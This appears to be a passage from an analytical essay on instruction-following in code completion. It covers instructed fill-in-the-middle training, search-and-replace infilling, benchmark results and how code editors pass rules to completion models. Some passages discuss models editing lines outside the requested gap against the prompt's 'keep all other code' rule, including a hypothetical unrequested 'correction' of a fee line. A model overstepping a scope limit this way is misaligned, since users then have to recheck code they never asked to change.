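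Sun and colleagues conclude that mixing instructions with code confuses the models. The comparison does favour a separate section, since everything else about the examples was the same. The harm from comments is surprising, however, because every comment in the training data described the lines that followed it, which should have taught the models to rely on comments more. Given Qwen's failed runs, a second attempt with other random seeds would be worthwhile before giving up on comments. The separate section may not need a special marker. After similarly short training, the C3 version of Qwen followed instructions well when they were in a chat prompt.

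The more recent *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) helps to explain why comments are unreliable as requests. It examines when models write a placeholder such as `# Your code here` or `pass` instead of finishing a function. The models completed an empty function in files that opened with different comments. Some of the comments were typical of homework files, including one that told students to implement each function, and others were typical of finished files, such as an answer key.

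Models left placeholders more often under the homework comments, even though those comments are instructions to write code. Across 23 models, the typical rate of placeholders was 61.8% under the homework comments and 18.2% under the others. The models had evidently learned that functions in homework files are often empty.

To rule out the instructions as the cause, the researchers also compared comments without verbs. Changing one word in a file path, as in `starter.py` and `solution.py`, raised the rate of placeholders by about 17 points.

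The effect also appears in FIM inputs. When the suffix contained an unfinished function, the share of placeholders rose from 1.2% to between 27% and 49% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, depending on the function, and to about 98% for the 3B version. Zhang, Yu and Zhang tested only four models this way and looked only at the first line of each answer. When three chat models could answer freely in a chat template, the placeholders disappeared.

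So the same words can work as a request in chat and as a description of the file in a completion, which is a strong argument for marking instructions separately. Base models do use some comments, as their gains of 15 and 16 points show. A comment that describes the next few lines matches a common pattern in public code, but a general order at the top of a file may match the pattern of an unsolved exercise.

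### Comments that developers really wrote

GPT-4.1 was given the missing code when it wrote the test instructions, which makes them unusually helpful. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that a comment raises pass@1 only when it describes a correct solution. Weaker models improved when given such comments by a stronger source, but when they had to write the comments themselves, three of the four didn't benefit, and the best recovered only about 24% of the improvement. Part of the gain on Sun and colleagues' tests may therefore come from GPT-4.1 having already worked out what the missing lines need to do. A programmer who hasn't written the code yet might give a less precise description.

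The revised paper includes a more natural test, with 100 TODO and FIXME comments from 75 repositories. Developers leave these comments to mark unfinished or faulty code. Each task pairs a comment with the code a developer later wrote to address it.

Sun and colleagues started with 1,803 candidates and used simple rules to pick 435, favouring short comments and multi-line gaps. Claude scored how well each comment matched the code. A further check removed comments that weren't requests, that made sense only beside code the developer had since deleted, or that contained the answer word for word. Two of the researchers reviewed the final set.

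The base and IFIM versions differed only slightly on these tasks. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could miss a moderate advantage for IFIM and can't confirm a small one. The longer gaps may also have put the models at a disadvantage, since they had trained on gaps of one to three lines. But IFIM's advantage may also depend on instructions that resemble GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for both training and the two main tests, using the same prompt.

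Even this set is cleaner than real-world requests. The filtering removed comments like "TODO: fix this", which are common but contain almost no information a model can use. The comments also came from finished work, so developers had managed to carry out every request.

### When the instruction contradicts the code

An accurate instruction and the surrounding code usually imply the same completion, so a correct completion doesn't show which one the model relied on. To tell their effects apart, Sun and colleagues rewrote instructions to contradict the code around the gap. In the deposit function, such an instruction might be "filter out positive numbers", although the function's name and surrounding code suggest the opposite.

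The base model followed 54.4% of these instructions and the IFIM version followed 80.9%. This is the best evidence that IFIM changes how a model treats an instruction, because the models couldn't have inferred the requested behaviour from the file alone. It is also the closest the paper comes to measuring adherence directly, since its other tests mostly measure whether the code works.

The unit tests still checked for the original behaviour, so following a wrong instruction could make an answer fail. With the wrong instructions, Pass@1 was 59.6% for the base model and 56.7% for the IFIM version. With no instruction, both base models had scored at least 68.6%, and both IFIM versions at least 76.3%. Compared with no instruction, a wrong one therefore lowered Pass@1 by at least 9 points for the base model and by more than 19 for the IFIM version.

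These numbers don't fit together easily, though. If following a reversed instruction always broke the tests, adherence and pass@1 couldn't add up to more than 100%. For the IFIM version they add up to 137.6%. If both rates cover the same tasks, at least 37.6% of its answers followed the reversed instruction and still passed:

80.9% + 56.7% − 100% = 37.6%

For the base model, the minimum is 14.0%. Perhaps many of the rewritten instructions didn't really contradict what the tests check, or adherence was judged too generously. Adherence may also have been measured on only some of the tasks, since both pass rates correspond to whole numbers out of 312 (186 and 177) but neither adherence rate does. The 26.5-point difference between the two models is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but 80.9% may overstate how often the IFIM version would adhere to an instruction that really contradicted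 the tests.

Whether a programmer wants the model to follow such an instruction depends on what the instruction contradicts. Someone might be turning `net_deposits` into a function that totals withdrawals, and plan to rename it afterward. In that case "filter out positive numbers" is right, and the old name and tests are wrong, so code that correctly follows the instruction would fail the tests. A model that stuck to the context would get in the way of every change of this kind.

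An instruction to replace the list `entries` with a set is different, since literal obedience would crash the program at the suffix's call to `append`. A careful model could build the set under another name and copy its contents into the list, which would satisfy the instruction and keep the suffix working. (A set would also merge deposits of the same size, so the total might be wrong anyway.)

The programmer may also have written "filter out" by mistake when they meant "keep". In chat, a model can point out the conflict before or after it writes the code. A completion has to be code that fits the gap, so the model has no good way to point this out, and the programmer may accept the result without noticing the mistake.

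Models can give words too much weight even without IFIM. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each. In one, they changed a comment or name to contradict the code, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". In the other, they changed the code and left the comments and names unchanged. They then asked four open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to predict what each function returns.

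The conflicts lowered the share of correct predictions by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading words. The researchers had chosen pairs that caused a conflict for at least one of the models, so the average drop is probably larger than it would be for ordinary code. According to *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly worked out what a function did, then gave a different answer because a false comment claimed that one of the function's steps had no effect.

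In these tests, models read existing code, and the code determines what happens, so a misleading comment is wrong. But when a programmer asks for new code, the words may be the only record of what they want. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore describe sensitivity to such cues as both useful and hazardous. A separate instruction section could reduce the hazard by letting a model treat a new request differently from an outdated comment. IFIM's training doesn't teach that distinction explicitly, because it includes no examples deliberately built so that an old comment in the prefix contradicts the new instruction.

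Adding such examples would be fairly easy. A test could then separately vary the outdated comment, the function's name and the code the suffix depends on. The most useful model would follow the instruction rather than the comment or the name, but still produce a middle that works with the suffix.

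## Search-and-replace infilling: letting chat models answer as an edit

IFIM gives a base model a place to receive instructions. A chat model already has one, but it often fails to start and stop its answer at exactly the right characters. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang et al., released in January 2026 and accepted at ACL 2026) introduces search-and-replace infilling (SRI), which keeps the chat template but has the model answer with an edit. The edit contains a copy of the lines around the gap and a new version of those lines.

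### Copying the lines before changing them

The comment `/* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */` marks the gap. The model first writes a SEARCH block that copies the marker and the nearby lines, then a REPLACE block with the same lines and the gap filled in. The prompt limits edits to a ten-line window around the marker. An editor applies the edit by finding the SEARCH text in the file and replacing it with the REPLACE text.

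Version-control tools usually store a change as a patch, which identifies lines partly by number. Language models often get the numbers wrong, so identifying lines by their content is safer. Software can then convert the edit into an ordinary patch.

In the paper's example, a function has no body, and the code around it contains a loop with the wrong variable. A single edit writes the body and corrects the variable. Here is a similar case built on the deposit function, without the rows of symbols that separate the blocks in the real format:

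```
SEARCH
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    /* MIDDLE CODE TO COMPLETE */

for account in accounts:
    print(net_deposits(customer.amounts, fee))

REPLACE
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    return sum(a for a in amounts if a >= 0) - fee

for account in accounts:
    print(net_deposits(account.amounts, fee))
```

The loop calls each item `account` but then uses `customer`, which is undefined, so the program would crash even if the function body were correct. A model using FIM tokens can't fix the name because it is in the suffix.

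Zhang and colleagues compare the SEARCH block to reasoning before an answer, since the model has to find and check the existing code before it writes anything new. Copying that code may also help because chat models often spoil a correct middle by repeating a line from the prefix or suffix, and in an edit those lines are supposed to be there.

### How much of the loss an edit recovers

The researchers gave base models FIM tokens and gave chat models either a worded prompt or a prompt for an edit. The worded scores are the best from their three prompts. These are the results for two model families from 2024:

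| Model and format | SAFIM | CrossCodeEval (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, base, FIM tokens | 79.6% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat, worded prompt | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat, edit | 73.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base, FIM tokens | 70.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chat, worded prompt | 38.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chat, edit | 54.4% | 44.4% |

With a natural-language prompt, DeepSeek-V3's chat version scored 19.6 points below the base version on SAFIM. The edit format recovered 13.7 of those points, or 70%. On CrossCodeEval, it recovered 75% of the gap. For Qwen, it recovered 50% on SAFIM and 62% on CrossCodeEval.

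The edit format helped less with longer gaps. On CrossCodeLongEval, DeepSeek-V3 recovered only 37% of its loss. This may be because every answer was limited to 256 tokens, and an edit uses some of them on copied lines.

The same chat model produced both chat scores, so a large part of its poor performance with a worded prompt can't be due to lost ability. But the scoring also differed, because the researchers' script removes the unchanged lines around the new code in each edit. They describe no similar step for the worded answers, where a repeated line would remain and probably break the program. In NVIDIA's experiment, trimming alone roughly tripled the same Qwen chat model's score on SAFIM's Python tasks. Trimming repeated prefix and suffix text from the worded answers would show how much of the edit format's advantage remains.

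The script can also score edits too generously because it never compares the SEARCH block with the file. A model could miscopy a line in both blocks and still get full marks for the middle, although an editor would not find the miscopied line in the file.

Bare FIM tokens recover about as much of the loss as the edit format does. With them, Qwen 32B's chat version scored 57.4% on SAFIM in Chang and colleagues' tests, so the edit format probably isn't better for this model. The edit format's advantage is that the user's message can still contain instructions.

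### Strong chat models can manage with a plain request

Some newer chat models do well with an ordinary natural-language prompt. Each cell below gives the score with the best such prompt, then the score when the model answers with an edit. The models came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, except Qwen3-Coder, which came out in July 2025.

| Chat model | SAFIM | CrossCodeEval (exact match) | ExecRepoBench |
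|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0 / 74.4 | 57.5 / 60.8 | 61.2 / 67.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6 / 73.8 | 56.1 / 62.9 | 52.1 / 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 / 67.5 | 46.1 / 45.8 | 41.4 / 59.6 |
| o3-mini | 35.8 / 69.7 | 23.7 / 27.6 | 43.0 / 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.0 / 58.3 | 49.6 / 40.8 | 37.9 / 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.8 / 19.8 | 43.8 / 6.8 | 41.1 / 31.1 |

With a natural-language prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's base version on all five tests in the study, including SAFIM, where it scored 72.0% to the base model's 70.0%. So at least one chat model can fill gaps well without special tokens or a special answer format. Chat training may still have hurt Claude's infilling, but we can't check because Anthropic hasn't released a base version to compare it with. DeepSeek-V3's base version scored higher than Claude on SAFIM and on the three tests that use exact match.

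GPT-4.1 gained nothing from the edit format on CrossCodeEval or RepoEval, and lost about two points on CrossCodeLongEval. Yet it gained 9.5 points on SAFIM and 18.2 on ExecRepoBench, which rely mostly or entirely on unit tests. The edits may have fixed the edges of its answers without making it any more likely to write the exact line in the original file.

Qwen3-Coder's large gains are weak evidence about models that weren't trained on the format. Zhang and colleagues say they built the method into the whole Qwen3-Coder series, so this model had probably seen the format in training. An implausibly low baseline also exaggerates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with reasoning switched on. With a worded prompt, the model scored 9.1% on RepoEval, compared with 49.3% without reasoning. Its answers were probably cut off or extracted wrongly, so the rise to 53.0% when it answered with an edit is weak evidence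 about the format's effect.

Chat models look especially good on ExecRepoBench. Given a worded prompt, all 23 ready-made chat models beat the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B there, even GPT-4o mini, which scored 28.0% to the base model's 25.7%. But the base models' low scores seem to reflect something other than coding ability. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 22.0%, so making the model 64 times larger added less than four points, while the same increase doubled the score on SAFIM. Perhaps the base models wrote the right code in the large repository files and then failed to stop.

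### Gemini and the missing marker

On SAFIM, the edit format raised the scores of all 19 non-Gemini off-the-shelf chat models but lowered those of all four Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped by 43 points. The paper says the edit format consistently brings large gains, but its main results leave out the Gemini models, whose scores appear in the appendix.

Zhang and colleagues found that the Gemini models often failed to copy the SEARCH block exactly or left out the marker. In one example from a Gemini 1.5 model, both blocks contain the same function, so the edit changes nothing, and neither block contains the marker. The scoring script would extract an empty answer from this edit, even if the function was correct.

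The researchers suspect that Gemini's chat training tied it too closely to other answer formats. That may be right, but the problem doesn't seem to affect every Gemini model equally. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before it answers lost only about one point on SAFIM, though the comparison isn't clean because its worded score was much lower to begin with, at 44.6%.

These are instruction-following failures, since the prompt requires the SEARCH block to contain the marker. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also unusually weak on C3-Bench's scope constraints, another task in which correct code fails if the model doesn't respect the boundaries.

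A later Gemini model handles exact formats better, at least in a different setting. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models can format tool calls correctly for five coding tools, each with its own rules. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 87.0%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5. But results differed greatly between formats. GLM-4.7 scored 100% with one tool and zero with another, so a model's success with tool calls doesn't guarantee that it can copy a SEARCH block.

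### Training on 20,000 edits

To test what training on edits adds, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to produce SRI-Coder. They made 200,000 edit examples from public code in more than 50 programming languages and used 20,000 of them. Function bodies made up 40% of the gaps, and the rest were split equally among multi-line blocks, single lines and random spans. They added 60,000 general programming question-and-answer pairs and 100 safety examples. Training ran for 853 steps of 256 examples, or between two and three passes through the data.

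The researchers started from the base versions so that any infilling examples in Qwen's official chat training would not affect the results. SRI-Coder is therefore a new chat model, not a repaired version of the official one. NVIDIA's experiment is better evidence on whether an existing chat model can be repaired, because some of its models started from chat versions.

SRI-Coder-32B scored 57.6% on CrossCodeEval, compared with 57.1% for the base model and 44.4% for the official chat version answering with an edit. It scored slightly below the base model on SAFIM, although the paper says it beat the base model on all five tests. The paper reports a SAFIM average of 69.9% for SRI-Coder-32B and 70.0% for the base model, but SRI-Coder-32B's four category scores average 68.9%. The reported average for the 14B version is also too high, by two points.

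The next table separates ExecRepoBench from the other tests. Its middle column averages the scores on CrossCodeEval, RepoEval, CrossCodeLongEval and SAFIM, using the corrected SAFIM averages.

| Model size | Average of four tests, base / SRI-Coder | ExecRepoBench, base / SRI-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.9 / 22.8 | 22.0 / 36.8 |
| 1.5B | 39.8 / 38.7 | 17.2 / 46.0 |
| 3B | 43.7 / 43.6 | 22.3 / 48.6 |
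| 7B | 47.6 / 47.0 | 19.8 / 51.5 |
| 14B | 52.3 / 51.2 | 22.6 / 59.7 |
| 32B | 53.9 / 54.5 | 25.7 / 61.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the edit format's advantage grows with model size, but the four tests in the middle column show hardly any advantage. The smallest model clearly does worse with edits, probably because it struggles with the more complicated format, and from 1.5B upward the two versions score within about a point of each other. Nearly all of SRI-Coder's lead comes from ExecRepoBench, where the base models' scores look suspicious.

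Still, SRI-Coder nearly matches the base model on these tests while working inside a chat template. This is a good result, because the official 32B chat version lost 31.5 points on SAFIM with a natural-language prompt.

The small lead on CrossCodeEval also depends on the size of the editing window. The researchers tried windows of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 lines and chose 10, which gave the best score on that test. With any of the other sizes, SRI-Coder-32B would have scored between 54.9% and 56.1%, below the base model. They chose the window using the same benchmarks on which they report the final results, so the model's reported score may be slightly inflated.

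### Edits against worded answers on the same data

The researchers also turned the same 20,000 examples into three sets of natural-language requests and trained a 32B model on each. SRI-Coder had a higher average completion score than all three models and, unlike them, didn't get worse at general programming tasks.

Because the code was the same, this is better evidence for the edit format than the comparison with untrained chat models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that worded infilling teaches a model to write fragments, which harms its ability to write whole programs. But an edit is also a fragment, with just a few more lines around it. Repeating each training setup several times would help show how much the scores vary by chance, which one run per format can't do.

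Worded training can still work well with more data. The C3 version of Qwen 32B, trained on 200,000 worded examples, came within two points of SRI-Coder on CrossCodeEval and SAFIM but was eight points behind on CrossCodeLongEval. The edit format may need fewer examples to reach the same level, but we can't tell from these scores because the two projects used different data.

SRI-Coder is much less flexible than these results suggest. With a natural-language prompt, the 32B version scored 11.3% on CrossCodeEval and 9.8% on SAFIM, far below the official chat version's 23.4% and 38.5%. Perhaps it still produced an edit, which was scored as if it were only the missing code. If so, training the model to produce edits stopped it from following a clear request for something else. Reading a few of the failed answers would show whether this happened.

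The researchers report that SRI takes almost the same time as FIM for models of the same size, which is surprising because an edit that fills three lines may have to copy ten others twice. The difference may be small because reading the input takes up most of the time with long files. The base models may also have kept writing after filling the gap, which would make FIM look slower than it needs to be. Someone who wants a three-word completion in an editor might notice the extra copying more than a benchmark average suggests.

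### Does familiarity explain the gains?

Zhang and colleagues offer two arguments for why edits work better than worded requests. The first is mathematical. They imagine a perfectly clear prompt, C*, and a real prompt, C, that describes the same task less precisely. At each token t, the real prompt lowers the probability of the correct token by a fraction εₜ. For a correct answer S with L tokens:

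P(S | C) = P(S | C*) × (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_L)

Small losses compound, so if each ε is 0.01, a 100-token answer is only about 37% as likely as it would be with the perfect prompt. The researchers conclude that a natural-language request makes it practically impossible to generate a particular correct answer.

This argument overstates the harm, since Claude Sonnet 4 filled 72.0% of SAFIM's gaps after a worded request. It assumes that the prompt makes the correct token less likely at every step, but the first few correct tokens often make the rest obvious. Once a model has written `for amount in`, the wording of the request matters much less. If only the first five tokens each became 10% less likely, the whole answer would be 59% as likely as before, however long it was. The researchers start by showing that the two prompts lead to different predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler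 divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. But the predictions can differ without the correct token becoming less likely.

The formula can apply to edit prompts as well as worded ones. An edit prompt can also be imprecise, and its answer is longer, so there are more chances for error.

The second argument is more useful because it comes with an experiment. Code models train on large amounts of material from version control, including records of what programmers changed. Zhang and colleagues think edits work because they resemble this material, while a conversation about missing code doesn't. They took 1,000 gaps from CrossCodeEval and measured how predictable the correct middle was to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's base version under each format. Their measure was perplexity, which for a middle of M tokens is:

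perplexity = exp(−(1/M) × Σ log P(mₜ | prompt, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of one in four.

| Format | Perplexity of the correct middle |
|---|---|
| Edit | 3.89 |
| Worded: form with labelled slots | 4.98 |
| Worded: plain request | 5.42 |
| Worded: code review | 6.15 |

For a ten-token middle, the drop from 5.42 to 3.89 makes the correct code about 28 times as likely.

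Copying could also explain the lower perplexity, even if the model had never seen a SEARCH block. In an edit, the model has just copied the line before the gap when it starts on the new code, so it can continue left to right as usual. In a worded prompt, the whole suffix and some instructions come between the prefix and the answer.

Four conditions would separate the explanations:

| | With the SEARCH and REPLACE markers | With newly invented markers |
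|---|---|---|
| Model copies the nearby lines | The current edit format | Tests copying without a familiar format |
| Model writes only the new code | Tests a familiar format without copying | Tests neither |

The scores should drop when the markers change if familiarity matters most, and when the nearby lines disappear if copying does. The same test should include FIM tokens, which the base model knows well, and chat models, whose performance the researchers want to explain. Separate scores for the three worded prompts would also help. The prompt with labelled slots had the lowest perplexity, so it should also produce the most correct code, but the paper reports only the score of whichever prompt did best.

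Qwen3-Coder-Next, a later model with 80 billion parameters, offers some support for the familiarity explanation. Its developers found that edits worked better than FIM tokens inside a chat template with the same amount of data, though the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives no scores. They also think familiarity is the likely reason. They had already trained the model on changes from GitHub projects, some of them written in the search-and-replace format, so the result is unsurprising and doesn't show how well the format would work in a model without that training.

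The Qwen team also supplies a program that turns the model's edits into ordinary completions, so a code editor can use the method without changing how it displays suggestions.

### Permission to change other lines

An edit can do things that a middle can't. In the deposit function, an instruction to call the list `kept_amounts` is a trap for a model that can write only in the gap, because the code on both sides uses `entries`. With an edit, the model can rename the list everywhere in the function:

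```python
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    kept_amounts = []
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount >= 0:
            kept_amounts.append(amount)
    kept_amounts.append(-fee)
    return sum(kept_amounts)
```

This follows the instruction and works. Some implementation constraints that make no sense when the model can only fill a gap become reasonable once it can also change the surrounding lines.

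The same freedom can help when the surrounding code is faulty. Zhang and colleagues built a version of CrossCodeEval with errors within five lines of the gap. These are the exact-match scores:

| Model and format | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base, FIM tokens | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chat, edit | 14.0% |
| SRI-Coder-32B, edit | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, base, FIM tokens | 0.0% |
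| DeepSeek-V3, chat, edit | 24.5% |

The zeros probably follow from the rules of the test. If an answer has to include the corrected lines, a model that can write only in the gap will always fail, however good it is. The edit scores are more informative, and they suggest that models can often complete code and repair it at the same time.

The errors aren't very realistic, though. In one sample, two words in the first line of a loop are swapped, a mistake a hurried programmer might make. In others, the characters of a line are so scrambled that the model has to reconstruct the original line. Real mistakes, such as an outdated function name or a slightly wrong condition, are harder to spot because the code still looks normal.

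The method also contradicts its published prompt, which tells the model to write only the missing code while "keeping all other code exactly as is". In the paper's own example, the model breaks this rule by correcting the loop variable. Most programmers would welcome the correction, but strictly speaking the model did not follow the instruction. A prompt that said "correct obvious errors nearby" would remove the contradiction and let researchers test whether the model changes other lines only when the prompt allows it.

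That difference matters a great deal for scope constraints. Someone who asks for "only the loop" may not want a model to rename variables or tidy up the next function. A model might also treat fees as positive and "correct" the fee line in the deposit function, which would charge customers the wrong amount. With an ordinary completion, the programmer has to check only the new lines, but with an edit they have to check the old ones as well.

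A short program can detect whether an edit stayed inside the gap:

```python
def stays_in_gap(search, replace, marker):
    before, after = search.split(marker)
    return (len(replace) >= len(before) + len(after)
            and replace.startswith(before)
            and replace.endswith(after))
```

The paper doesn't report how often the models changed correct lines outside the gap. Some of these changes lower the score on the ordinary completion tests, because the altered lines end up in the extracted answer, but the score doesn't distinguish them from a badly filled gap.

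None of these experiments asked for a particular algorithm, control structure or number of lines. The prompts contained a fixed set of formatting rules, and the scores measure whether the completed code was correct. SRI makes it easy to add a request such as "use a while loop" to the chat message, but the results don't show whether a model would follow it. C3-Bench, which several of the same researchers, including Zhang and Cui, released in the same month, would be an obvious way to test this. Running its implementation tasks on SRI-Coder with and without the instructions would measure the gain from the instructions. The scope tasks would also need the additional check on surrounding lines, because otherwise a model could pass by writing the right loop even if it also rewrote the code below it.

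## Instructions at the cursor in working code editors

Researchers choose where to put the instruction in an experiment, but in a working code editor the software determines which instructions reach which model. A rule that applies to every chat request may therefore never reach the model that completes code as the programmer types.

Many teams write such rules once, in a project file often called `AGENTS.md`. A typical rule is "use snake_case for database columns". GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant available in Microsoft's editor VS Code, has a feature for this called custom instructions. The equivalent in Cursor, a code editor built around AI, is called rules.

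### Standing rules and inline completion

In early December 2026, VS Code's guide to custom instructions said that they "don't apply to inline suggestions as you type." In August 2026, Cursor's *Rules* said that "Rules do not impact Cursor Tab or other AI features." Cursor Tab is the editor's completion feature. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions*, a reference table from July 2026, lists chat, agents, code review and the command line, but not inline completion.

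Custom instructions still don't seem to affect code completions in 2026. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) warned that "custom instructions are not taken into account for code completions." A reply in *How do I get cursor to actually follow my coding rules?*, a forum thread about a December 2025 version of Cursor, describes the same limit.

The editors probably differ in whether they apply custom instructions to a request typed into a box at the cursor. Cursor's rules don't apply to Inline Edit, its version of this box. GitHub describes inline chat as one way to prompt Copilot Chat, which supports custom instructions, so those instructions should apply to inline chat too.

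An inline suggestion that breaks a team's rule therefore doesn't show that the model fails to follow instructions, because the model never received the rule. Some programmers find this frustrating. In the forum post *Rules Usage in Cursor Tab*, a programmer whose team mostly uses Tab asks for it to support at least a compact set of rules.

Speed may be one reason for the limit, since a longer input takes longer to process. But rules at the start of the input rarely change, so the software could often reuse its earlier calculations for them.

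### Two ways to ask for a while loop

Suppose a programmer wants a while loop in the deposit function. One way is to type a comment and pause on the line below it:

```python
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    entries = []
    # filter out negative numbers; use a while loop

    entries.append(-fee)
    return sum(entries)
```

VS Code's official guide to inline suggestions recommends writing comments that instruct the model, such as "use recursion", which is an implementation constraint like those in C3-Bench. The guide doesn't report how often the model follows these instructions.

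The other way is to open inline chat and type the request there. The programmer can first select some code to narrow the request. A screenshot in VS Code's *Inline chat* shows a factorial function without recursion, produced by one such request. VS Code's *AI features cheat sheet* suggests a request that limits what can change: "Handle empty input without changing other behavior."

The two ways compare as follows in VS Code:

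| | Comment above the cursor | Inline chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A completion model | A chat model that the programmer can choose |
| What the model sees | Code around the cursor and context from other files | The request, code in the active editor and sometimes other files |
| What it may change | Usually only the gap, though some suggestions edit nearby or distant lines | Existing code as well as new code |
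| When it starts | Automatically, as the programmer types or pauses | When the programmer sends the request |
| How the programmer reviews it | Dimmed text to accept in full, in part or not at all | A comparison of old and new code, to keep or undo |

GitHub trains its own models for Copilot's completions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a newer model produces tokens three times as fast and has a 12% higher acceptance rate. Neither figure shows whether the model follows comments better.

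The completion model also has less control over what the programmer sees. According to VS Code (2025), the extension adjusts the model's code to fit the file's style, indentation and syntax, then applies a step called "multi-line intelligence" before showing a suggestion. If someone asks for exactly three lines and gets one, the model may not have followed the instruction, or the extension may have shortened the answer. Someone testing the finished product needs the model's raw output to tell which happened.

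A comment also stays in the file until someone deletes it. "Filter out negative numbers" might be worth keeping, but "use a while loop" is useless once the loop is written. A marked instruction section like IFIM's would solve this, but the editors' guides don't describe one.

Copilot can sometimes infer what a programmer wants without a written instruction. Its next edit suggestions use the programmer's recent changes to predict the next one. If someone renames `entries` once, Copilot may suggest renaming it everywhere else. These suggestions don't help, however, with a method that the programmer hasn't started to write.

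### Time spent writing prompts

Sun and colleagues motivate IFIM partly by claiming that programmers spend 11.56% of their coding time writing prompts for a completion model and 14.05% writing new functionality themselves. The figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a study of 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Each participant worked on a programming task for about 12 minutes, then watched a recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

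The 14.05% appears directly in the study's results. The 11.56% fits its totals. Activities specific to Copilot took up 51.5% of the average session. Checking and editing suggestions accounted for 34.3%, and waiting for them for 4.2%, which leaves 13.0% for writing prompts and for accepting suggestions to check later:

51.5 − 34.3 − 4.2 = 13.0

In a 12-minute session, 11.56% is about 85 seconds, which is a substantial amount of time. Not all of it was spent writing instructions, because the category also includes writing code to get a suggestion, such as typing `def add_time` and waiting.

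The study's design may also have increased the time. Mozannar and colleagues showed the task descriptions as images so that participants would write their own prompts instead of pasting the text. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot. Completion models have changed a great deal since 2022, so I wouldn't use 11.56% as an estimate for programmers today.

One participant using Copilot wanted to find the largest value in a table of correlations and wrote a comment asking for its "indices", but Copilot suggested code that returned the value itself. The participant changed the comment to "print the two features most correlated" and accepted the next suggestion. Neither comment specified a method, so this example doesn't show that the model could follow an implementation constraint.

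Mozannar and colleagues counted 59 attempts to get code by writing a prompt, and 81.3% ended with an accepted suggestion. An attempt could include several rewrites of the prompt, so the success rate for first prompts can be no higher than that. People also accept code that they plan to fix, so acceptance is a poor measure of how well the model followed the prompt.

### Chat models behind the completion key

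*Copilot Arena* provides better evidence about how chat models perform as completion tools. Its VS Code extension showed programmers two suggestions at the cursor, each from a different model, and recorded which one they accepted. The models date from 2024.

To make the chat models usable, the researchers first prompted them to begin their output by repeating some of the prefix and end it by repeating some of the suffix. Software then removed from the output any text that was already in the file. The approach resembles search-and-replace infilling.

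They tested this on the 1,640 random spans in HumanEval Infilling. A 2024 blog post about *Copilot Arena* gives the share of well-formatted answers, and the later paper gives pass@1. Each cell below compares the ordinary prompt with the new one, with the prefix before the suffix in both cases:

| Chat model | Malformed answers, before / after | Pass@1, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% / 17% | 56.1% / 73.0% |
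| GPT-4o | 29% / 27% | 60.7% / 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% / 43% | 9.9% / 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% / 40% | 7.4% / 49.0% |

Most of Claude's improvement seems to come from giving more well-formed answers. The share of its well-formed answers that passed rose only from about 84% to 88% after the change, assuming that the blog post and the paper used comparable answers. The weaker models improved both in how often their answers were well-formed and in how often those answers passed.

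The researchers report that the new prompt helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt layout, but their table shows improvements in 33 of 36, or 92%. All three exceptions involve Gemini 1.5 models, which also did badly when Zhang and colleagues asked them for edits.

A rate of 17% to 43% malformed completions would still be terrible in an editor, but random spans are harder to fill than most real gaps. Arena, which publishes the leaderboard, reports that the team checked the collected completions by hand and found no significant formatting problems.

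### What programmers preferred

Based on the choices of 1,642 people over three months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new chat prompt shared the top tier with a DeepSeek model that used FIM. When the researchers switched the DeepSeek model to the chat prompt, its standing against the other models stayed about the same. A chat model can evidently compete with models trained to fill gaps once the formatting works.

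The ranking in *Copilot Arena* agreed most closely with Chatbot Arena's coding section, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Its correlations with three coding benchmarks scored by fixed tests were between −0.15 and 0.10. The paper attributes the difference partly to more realistic tasks. That's plausible, but with at most ten models, even a correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance.

The order of the two suggestions also strongly affected people's choices, with the top one chosen 86% of the time. The researchers randomized the order, which keeps this from favouring any model on average, but many votes still contain little information about quality. In the early data, people accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash almost equally often when they were on top (86.7% and 85% of the time), but less equally when they were on the bottom (23.4% and 12.8%).

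A programmer may accept a suggestion that ignores a written request because it works anyway. The researchers recorded whether a comment appeared within five lines above the cursor, so they could check whether the ranking changes in those cases. An even better check would be to read the comments that contain requests and judge both suggestions against them.

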